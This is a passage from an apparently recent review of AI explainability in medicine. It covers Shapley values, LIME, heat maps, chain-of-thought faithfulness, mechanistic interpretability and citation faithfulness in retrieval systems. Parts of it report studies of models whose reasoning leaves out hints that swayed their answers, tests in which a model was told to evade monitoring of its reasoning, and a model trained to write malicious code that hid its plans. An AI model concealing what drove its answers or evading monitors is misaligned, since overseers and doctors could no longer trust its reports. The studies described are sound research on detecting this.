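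Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models often fit a limited set of data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and argues that the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. This doesn't guarantee a readable model for any particular task. Models in the set can also be equally accurate overall and still disagree about one defendant, so reading one of them would explain its prediction but wouldn't show that the prediction was right.

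Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data, such as ages and numbers of arrests. For photographs, she describes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it trained on. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the computation, not an explanation added afterwards. Such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But the network also learns how to measure similarity during training, so a user can see that it matched two heads but not which aspect of them produced the match.

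None of these examples is much like an assistant that reads a patient's notes and writes a recommendation. A hospital could use a short scoring sheet to choose between two blood thinners, perhaps with no worse results. But Rudin's results give little reason to expect a readable substitute for a system that has to handle free text on any medical subject.

### Scores for each feature

A feature attribution method takes a black box and one of its inputs, and gives each feature of the input a number that represents its contribution to the output. Many of these methods use Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

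$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over every order in which the features could join.

Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant using her income and her debt. Without either feature the score is 0.50. It is 0.60 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.70 with both. Two features can join in two orders:

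| Order | Change when income joins | Change when debt joins |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10 |
| Debt, then income | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.20 | 0 |

One attraction of the method is that the two values add up to 0.20, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.70 and the starting score of 0.50. But debt gets a value of zero even though it changes the score in both orders, because averaging cancels the two effects. Debt lowers the score when it is added first and raises it when it is added after income, perhaps because a well-paid person with a mortgage has shown that she can keep up repayments.

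If the bank lends to anyone with a score above 0.65, the applicant gets her loan, and she would not have got it if the model had lacked the information about her debt. The zero is correct as an average over orders, but it would mislead an applicant who took it to mean that her debt made no difference to the decision.

The value $v(S)$ is also open to interpretation, because most models can't run with a feature missing. Software usually fills in the missing features with values from other people and averages the model's outputs. This can produce combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Shapley values can also differ depending on whether an applicant is compared with all applicants or only with successful ones. The number of possible feature sets doubles with every added feature. A model with 130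 features has more than $10^{39}$ sets, so programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of them or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model only has to match the black box for inputs close to the original. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to grade dementia from brain scans, each with more than 82% accuracy. The brain areas that LIME marked as important overlapped only partly across the three networks.

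There are at least two ways to read this result. The networks may really have used different areas, which would be consistent with Rudin's point that many different models can fit the same data. Or LIME may have described one or more of the networks badly. A doctor who saw only the coloured areas couldn't tell which had happened.

Rudin argues that counting how often a simple stand-in agrees with the black box isn't enough to test it. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user doesn't know which. The explanations could still be useful, since doctors use plenty of tests that are wrong more often than this, but the errors do matter if they fall mostly on unusual patients. Rudin's more basic objection is that a stand-in could agree with the black box every time and still reach its answers in a different way.

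Rudin's example is the news organisation ProPublica, which accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history. But its model assumed that each factor adds a fixed amount to the score, and COMPAS seems not to work that way. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, the model could have credited race with effects that really came from those two. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race at all beyond these correlations. Even then, COMPAS could treat Black defendants unfairly, because a score can harm a group without using race as an input. The example shows why agreement between two models' outputs is weak evidence that they work the same way. A better test would be to change a single entry in a defendant's record and run COMPAS again, but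 outsiders can't easily do this while the formula is secret.

### Where a network looks and what it finds there

Heat maps are feature attributions for images. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute". They look almost the same. Heat maps often highlight edges, which are the same whatever label a model gives the picture. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label. That map looks convincing because the colour falls on the dog, but readers don't see that the flute map highlights the dog too.

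Maps that show which area mattered but not why also cause trouble in medicine. Suppose a network classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and the map is brightest over the lower part of the left lung. That area may contain a cloudy patch, part of the outline of the heart, and a faint texture from the X-ray machine, any of which could have raised the output. A radiologist will probably assume that the patch did, because that is what she would have looked at, but the map doesn't show which feature was responsible.

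To find out which feature in the bright area mattered, an engineer has to change one and leave everything else alone. If the engineer digitally removes the cloudy patch and the output stays at pneumonia, the patch wasn't necessary. If altering the texture makes the diagnosis disappear, the network was probably responding to the machine. Blanking out the whole area is easier but less informative, because it removes all the candidates together and creates an image unlike any in the training data, which may be enough to change the output.

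Heat maps are more useful for revealing that a model relies on the wrong part of an image than for confirming that it works properly. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and referred to the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, so the word could predict disease well without being a sign of it. If a map is brightest over a printed word, the model can't be responding to a medical feature there. A bright area over the lungs is much weaker evidence that the model is working properly, since it could be responding to an irrelevant feature in that area.

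### Approximation and false understanding

In separate 2021 articles on medical AI, Babic and co-authors and Ghassemi and co-authors argue that post hoc explanations create false understanding. Durán and Jongsma illustrated this danger with the skin-cancer program. On this view, a doctor with a plausible explanation may be worse off than one with none, who at least knows that she doesn't understand the system.

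A common reply is that many scientific explanations are strictly false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Real molecules have size and do attract each other, yet the law explains why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside. Physicists understand gases better because of this idealized model. If a simplified account of a gas can explain its behavior, a simplified account of a neural network should be able to do the same.

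The reply answers those who reject post hoc explanations merely because they are approximate, but it is a weaker defence of the methods people use now. Physicists know roughly where the gas law fails, at high pressures and low temperatures, and can use a better equation there. A doctor looking at LIME's output for one patient has no comparable guide to where it fails. The Shapley value of zero for debt is an idealization that breaks down, and the applicant cannot tell this from the number. A bank could correct the false impression by also reporting how the effect of debt depends on income, though this would make the explanation longer.

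Letting people probe a system may also help them find where a simplified explanation fails. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations. Interactive systems that adapted to the user contributed most to people's understanding but were the least common. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field should stop trying to explain black-box systems to users and focus on having qualified experts verify the systems' predictions. They still think explanation tools are useful to developers looking for faults.

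### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many language models now write out a long passage of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, using everything written so far as input for the next piece, so the reasoning can affect the answer. A heat map drawn afterwards can't. But nothing in this process ensures that the reasoning mentions everything that affected the answer.

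Researchers test for omissions by planting hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, whose developers have released their weights. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then again with six types of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning and judged whether the model had acknowledged that its answer depended on the hint. For comparison, Young also used a method that first searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

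The five types of hint that consisted of added text influenced 10,276 answers. The table gives the percentage of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
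| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five types | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the rate also ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was almost unrelated to model size.

The two methods give very different results for the professor hint, possibly in part because the phrase search counted any mention of him. If the reasoning notes the professor's opinion, sets it aside and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the search would count that as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence might not. Young compared the methods with each other but not with human verdicts, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. Some of the models may also have switched to the hinted answer by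 chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Young's hints were also blunt, and a subtler influence might appear in the reasoning less often. The experiment is good evidence that omissions are common, but it doesn't establish exactly how common.

Users may see even less than these figures suggest, because many products hide the longer reasoning and show only the final answer or a short justification. Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers that matched the hint in the same experiment. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the visible answer didn't. The figure was 94.7% for one model and 19.6% for another. A final answer usually summarizes the reasoning and leaves out most of it, so these omissions weren't necessarily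 deliberate. They could still mislead the hospital doctor. If a note in the patient's record said that the head of cardiology preferred one drug, and this tipped the recommendation, she might read a sound paragraph about kidneys and never find out about the note's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every omission unfaithful. Any account in ordinary language has to leave out most of a network's computation, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. They tested this on three small models. A standard hint test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then took the passages that had failed and applied two other tests:

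- They replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer. In many settings more than 20% of the passages passed, and in one setting 60% did.
- They retrained the model to unlearn one step of the reasoning at a time, and checked whether its answer changed when it responded without writing any reasoning. For one model, at least half of the passages that they could test in this way contained a step that passed.

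These tests show that the reasoning contributed to the model's answer. They don't show that a reader could have learned from it why the model switched to the hinted answer, and without that information the reader can miss the best clue that the answer is wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question, and asked how likely it was that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. If $n$ responses switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of these mentioned the hint, the probability is

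$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which they averaged over the questions. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 for 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in data tags or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference. They take the rising figures as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness, which more attempts can make up for.

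The 0.9 sounds better than it is, because a doctor normally reads one response and not 16. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

So even with this result, 87% of individual responses could leave the hint out. A hospital could use the method to audit its assistant by generating many responses to the same case and looking for reasons that appear in only a few of them. The method would be much less helpful to a doctor reading a single response.

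An unmentioned hint can also influence the answer by changing the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways this might happen. The hint could lead to obviously bad logic, affect only how the model frames the question at the start, affect only how it weighs the evidence at the end, or introduce a slight bias that builds up from sentence to sentence. To tell these apart, researchers can cut the reasoning off at different points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and see where the answers begin to shift.

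A slow build-up would be the hardest of these for an expert to catch. In the blood-thinner case, every sentence of the assistant's reasoning might be true, but the reasoning might include one more risk of the first drug and one more benefit of the second than the evidence warrants. A specialist who checked it line by line would find nothing to correct. She would do better to write down what she thinks matters before reading the reasoning, and then look for what it leaves out.

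Newer models may not make this easier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that someone who reads it is less likely to detect misbehaviour. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how often everyday reasoning leaves out something important. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, but it says that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's chain of thought.

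### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a network work together to produce an output. Researchers record the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and infer what some of those numbers represent or do. They can test the inference by altering the numbers while the network runs.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find concepts that a model was using but had not written down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its next word. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts and over positions within them:

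$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

To read the activations at some point in a new text, the method multiplies them by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's own final step, which turns numbers into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write.

Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the list of words included "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the activations that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this one, a random swap of the same kind produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and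 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible heat map, because the researchers predicted the change's effect before making it.

The parts of the activations linked to words in this way never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variation, but they had a large effect on this sort of reasoning. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues identified the model's representation of a hidden step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped it from affecting the readable part.

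Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest readable concepts altogether. The model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but it did badly on questions that required a hidden step. It coped much better with school mathematics problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They think the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If so, written reasoning can be part of the computation even when it is incomplete.

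A concept can appear in a lens reading without affecting the output in question. In another experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens readings for all three tasks, even though the swap made no difference to the continuation. So if a doctor saw "kidney" near the top of a lens reading next to a recommendation, she couldn't take this as proof that the assistant had considered her patient's kidneys.

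The model may also use a concept that doesn't appear in the lens's readings. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, which required information about line length. Yet numbers appeared in the readings only when someone asked how long the line was or set a task that needed the number. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that routine processing can bypass the activations that the lens reads, and they warn that a harmful habit might too if training had reinforced it enough.

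The readings have other gaps. The basic method covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary represents as a single unit, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words. The list also doesn't show how its items relate. "Kidney", "drug" and "danger" could come from a warning that the drug is dangerous for people with bad kidneys, or from a conclusion that it isn't. Some readings make no sense. The swaps failed in a substantial minority of cases even in the larger models, so a failed swap wouldn't prove that a concept had played no part.

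The doctor would learn more if researchers altered the model's activations in her own case than if they only read them. If they altered the activations that represent poor kidney function and the recommendation changed, she would have evidence that kidney function had influenced it. But they would have tested only the factor they thought of. To certify the whole decision, they would have to show that no other factor, such as the cardiologist's preference or the fame of one of the drugs, had a decisive effect, and no current method can search for every possible influence.

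For now, these methods are better suited to auditing a model than to certifying its individual decisions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" at the start of responses to ordinary prompts, though the visible text looked harmless. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for human review, but they do not claim that monitoring it is enough to catch every harmful plan. The lens also requires access to a model's weights and activations. A hospital that rents its assistant from a developer usually has neither, so it would have to rely on the developer, or an auditor given access by the developer, to run the tests.

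## How source citation works and where it fails

A doctor can look up the papers that her hospital's AI assistant cites in a single answer, even if the hospital can't inspect the model's weights. What she learns from them depends on how the assistant came to cite them.

Most AI systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Suppose the doctor asks which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys. A typical system works like this:

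1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits a collection of papers into short passages, often of about 100 words, and builds an index of them.
2. A search program compares the question with the passages and ranks them. Simple programs count shared words and give rare words more weight. A slower program may then reorder the best results by meaning.
3. The software numbers the top few passages and adds them to the language model's input along with the question.
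4. The model writes the answer piece by piece. After each sentence it writes the number of a passage, which the website turns into a link.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the search misses the only trial on patients with failing kidneys, even a careful answer from the other passages may be misleading. The model also draws on its training as well as the passages when it writes, and nothing in the process keeps the two apart. It predicts the passage number the same way it predicts the rest of the text, so the number can be wrong.

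Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that these citations can't reflect how the model reached its answer, because they were found afterward. Citations that a model writes along with its sentences might reflect this, but nothing guarantees it. Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers, first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

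### Existence, support and use

Three separate tests apply to a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether the model used it to produce the statement. Passing the second test is usually called citation support.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. If the answer came from the document, the citation passes every test. But the model may have learned the answer in training and picked the document only because it matched. The document exists and supports the answer, but the model didn't get the answer from it. If the model instead cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the page doesn't support the answer either.

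Post-rationalization means writing an answer first and then attaching a source that did not produce it. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. A passage about the dangers of one blood thinner might lead the assistant to favor another, and the assistant might then cite that passage as evidence that the other drug is safe. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

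### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually summarise citation support with two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their cited sources, counting only statements that need a source.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

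$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{statements that their cited sources support}}{\text{statements that need a source}}$$

Suppose the assistant gives the doctor this invented answer:

| Statement | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kidneys clear drug A from the body | Paper 1 | Yes |
| Drug A can build up when the kidneys work badly | Paper 1 | Yes |
| The body clears drug B mostly without the kidneys | Paper 2 | Yes |
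| Drug B causes fewer serious bleeds in patients with failing kidneys | Paper 2 | No, its trial excluded such patients |
| Doctors should test the kidneys again after three months | None | No source to check |

Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Three of the five statements have support, so recall is 60%. If the assistant deleted its bad citation and left the claim about bleeding in place, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. A developer who reported only precision could then report a perfect score for an answer that was no better than before.

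Both scores can also mislead because they count every statement equally, although the doctor's choice depends mainly on the claim about bleeding. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, someone asked a model how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, but not for its answer of three months. Trivial citations like these can raise a system's average score.

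### Sources that don't exist

A model that picks a number from a list of retrieved passages can pick the wrong passage, but it can't easily invent one. Many commercial systems instead write out whole web addresses, which they can invent. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) tested the addresses that ten such systems, mostly from 2025, had cited in answer to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% didn't open. The researchers counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had never saved a page there. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were invented.

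Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the worst figure. For OpenAI's equivalent, 10% of the addresses were dead, but most of the dead ones had once led to real pages, which suggests that the system found them through an actual search. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" addresses may have belonged to real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, but these gaps in the archive would make the figures too high.

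Software can catch most of these failures. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a program that tests links, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. Dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two models. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because websites blocked it. Rao and colleagues sampled some of these and found that most were live. A much smaller model used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged.

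People who write with AI have also carried invented references into the published literature. For a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, worked with the company Grounded AI to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 contained at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear. If the rate were the same for all of the year's roughly 7 million publications, the total would be

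$$\frac{65}{4000} \times 7{,}000{,}000 \approx 114{,}000$$

This is a rough estimate. The software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand, so the real number could be higher. The sample came from five big publishers, which have more resources for checking references than small ones. Grounded AI sells reference-checking software, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but the journalists confirmed the 65 cases themselves.

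In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Their software compared each reference with the database record for its identification number, then searched four databases for any title that didn't match. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to about one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

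*Nature*'s figure for 2025 comes to about one publication in 62, roughly seven times the rate in the biomedical audit for the same year. Some of the gap probably reflects different subjects and publishers. Topaz and colleagues also left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number, and an invented paper may well have none. When their software flagged a reference as fabricated, it was right 91% of the time, but they did not measure how many fabrications it missed.

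Fabricated references are still rare, making up about one in 24,000 of those that Topaz and colleagues checked, but they aren't spread evenly. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, 18 of 30 checked references in one paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. The rate of fabrication was also 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. This matters to the hospital because a review is the sort of source its assistant might retrieve. The assistant could correctly report and cite a claim from a real review, even though the source that the review cites for it doesn't exist.

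### Sources that don't support the claim

Checking whether a source supports a statement requires reading the source and comparing the two. This is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. An early large test in medicine was SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025 in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. It split each answer into single statements, fetched the pages the answer cited, and had a model judge whether they supported each statement. The study tested seven models, all now old, with 800 questions. The best was GPT-4o with web search, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

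They also compared the judge with a panel of doctors, and the two agreed about 88% of the time. That is close enough to rank systems, but the percentages could still be off. If every disagreement was the judge's mistake and all the mistakes ran in the same direction, a measured support rate of 70% could really be 58% or 82%.

The failures in GPT-4o's answers were probably clustered. If each statement had a 70% chance of support, independently of the rest, an answer with four statements would be fully supported only

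$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

of the time. In fact slightly more than half the answers were, so unless most of them were very short, some answers must have had several unsupported statements and many had none. A doctor who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, published a test of 14 models working as deep research agents. Software extracted every citation from their reports and tried to open the link. A model then judged whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the statement. Eleven of the models were commercial, and five of those are shown here:

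| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A doctor who clicked a link and skimmed the page would usually find a working page on the right subject. She would notice an unsupported claim only if she searched the page for that specific fact, and readers seldom open the sources at all.

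Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average fall is

$$\frac{(78.6 - 16.7) + (80.0 - 57.9)}{2} = 42 \text{ percentage points}$$

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. This is plausible, but a longer search may also produce reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and two models are too few to show how general the effect is.

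The exact percentages warrant caution. The researchers all work for PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, so an independent repeat would be valuable. They don't name the model they used as the judge, and they reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand but don't report how often they agreed. For the relevance test, they cut each page to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words). If the support test used the same shortened text, the judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came later on the page. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

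It is also unclear how many questions each model answered. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130, but they say models produced a cited report for 83.3%, 93.3% or 96.7% of questions, depending on the model. Those percentages are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30, so each model may have answered only 30.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Onweller and colleagues call their support score "factual accuracy", but the judge compared each claim only with the cited page. A correct claim therefore fails if it cites the wrong page, and an error copied from the cited page passes.

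Other benchmarks report higher scores. Rao and colleagues cite one on which systems reached 78% to 94% for citation accuracy, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Much of the variation could come from what each benchmark counts. Imagine a report with 120 factual statements. It gives one citation each for 100 of them, 10 of the links are dead, and 70 of the remaining 90 sources support their statements. One report then earns three scores:

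$$\frac{70}{90} \approx 78\%, \qquad \frac{70}{100} = 70\%, \qquad \frac{70}{120} \approx 58\%$$

The highest score ignores dead links, the middle one is precision, and the lowest is recall. Onweller and colleagues' method moves the score towards recall because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but the method also counts sentences they never meant the source to cover. Judges also differ on whether they accept partial support.

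### Which agent makes the mistake

A deep research system usually consists of several language models, or agents, with different jobs. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A fact can lose its source whenever one agent passes material to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) traced such errors to the agent that introduced them.

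They took sentences whose citations didn't support them and compared each with what the agent that wrote it had received. They sorted the errors into four types:

- a hallucination, where nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence
- reliance on uncited input, where the support comes from notes that had no source
- an uncited output, where the notes had a source and the agent left it off
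- insufficient citations, where the agent kept some of the sources it needed and dropped others

If the agent's sentence passed, the researchers repeated the test on the agent that had supplied its material. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the top-ranked open-source system on a common benchmark at the time, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent's notes supported the sentence, but the report didn't give the reader the sources needed to check it. A missing or inadequate citation is therefore weak evidence that the system made something up, at least in AI-Q. In TrajectoryKit, a system that ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations.

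The orchestrator's large share partly reflects the method, which starts with the final report and stops at the first agent found to have made an error. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues tested samples of each agent's work separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in only 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. A language model again made these judgments, and it chose the same label as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

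Hirsch and colleagues then tested two repairs on AI-Q. One replaced the researcher's notes with short extracts from the original pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The gains in recall aren't much larger than the statistical uncertainty in 50 reports, but an improvement makes sense because an agent that reads the original text is less likely to repeat a mistake from the notes.

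### How human authors compare

Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people checked about 32,000 quotations in medical articles against their sources. A quotation here means any statement with a reference, not only copied words. About 17% were wrong, and roughly half of those errors were serious. The error rate hadn't clearly improved over time.

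Whether AI cites sources better than people do depends on the measure. In Onweller and colleagues' test, 23% to 61% of claims from commercial models lacked support, which is worse than the human figure. But Baethge and Jergas's human figure covers only statements that had a reference, so it is closer to the share of citations that fail (one minus precision). On that measure AI-Q, with 12% of its citations failing, looks slightly better than medical authors. This doesn't show that it is better, because a language model judged AI-Q's citations, while people checked the medical articles, perhaps more strictly.

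Human errors also limit what the assistant can achieve by reporting its sources correctly. Suppose 90% of its citations support its claims, and the claims it takes from review articles have an 8% chance of seriously misreporting the original study. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that a claim taken from a review survives both steps is

$$0.90 \times 0.92 \approx 83\%$$

A test of citation support would record 90%, because it checks only the review. For an important claim, the doctor should follow the review's reference to the original trial.

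### Sources the model didn't use

Reading a source can't show whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to test this, called a planting probe. Khan and Bhuyan repeated it with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026).

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan gave the model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. Another passage summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of the cartoon passage and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

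The model could sometimes cite the altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract a control rate, which is how often the model cites the same passage without the plant:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

In their main version, they plant words in a passage that the model retrieved but didn't cite for the claim. Removing the words restores the original input, so the model gives its original answer and the control rate is zero almost by definition. On one set of questions, the model followed the planted words in 52 of 371 cases, so the attributable rate was 14.0%.

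The control matters more when the words are planted in a passage that the model already cites for something else. The model cited these passages somewhere in its answer in all 69 cases without the planted words, but in only 58 (84%) with them. By this measure, planting the words made a citation less likely, although the 84% alone would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization.

Wallat and colleagues had run the probe on Command R+ without such a control, and reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. That figure is for words planted in relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. For random passages, the rate was 12%. Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, with 7 billion weights against Command R+'s 104 billion. Their main version gave rates of 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth set with passages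 from web pages.

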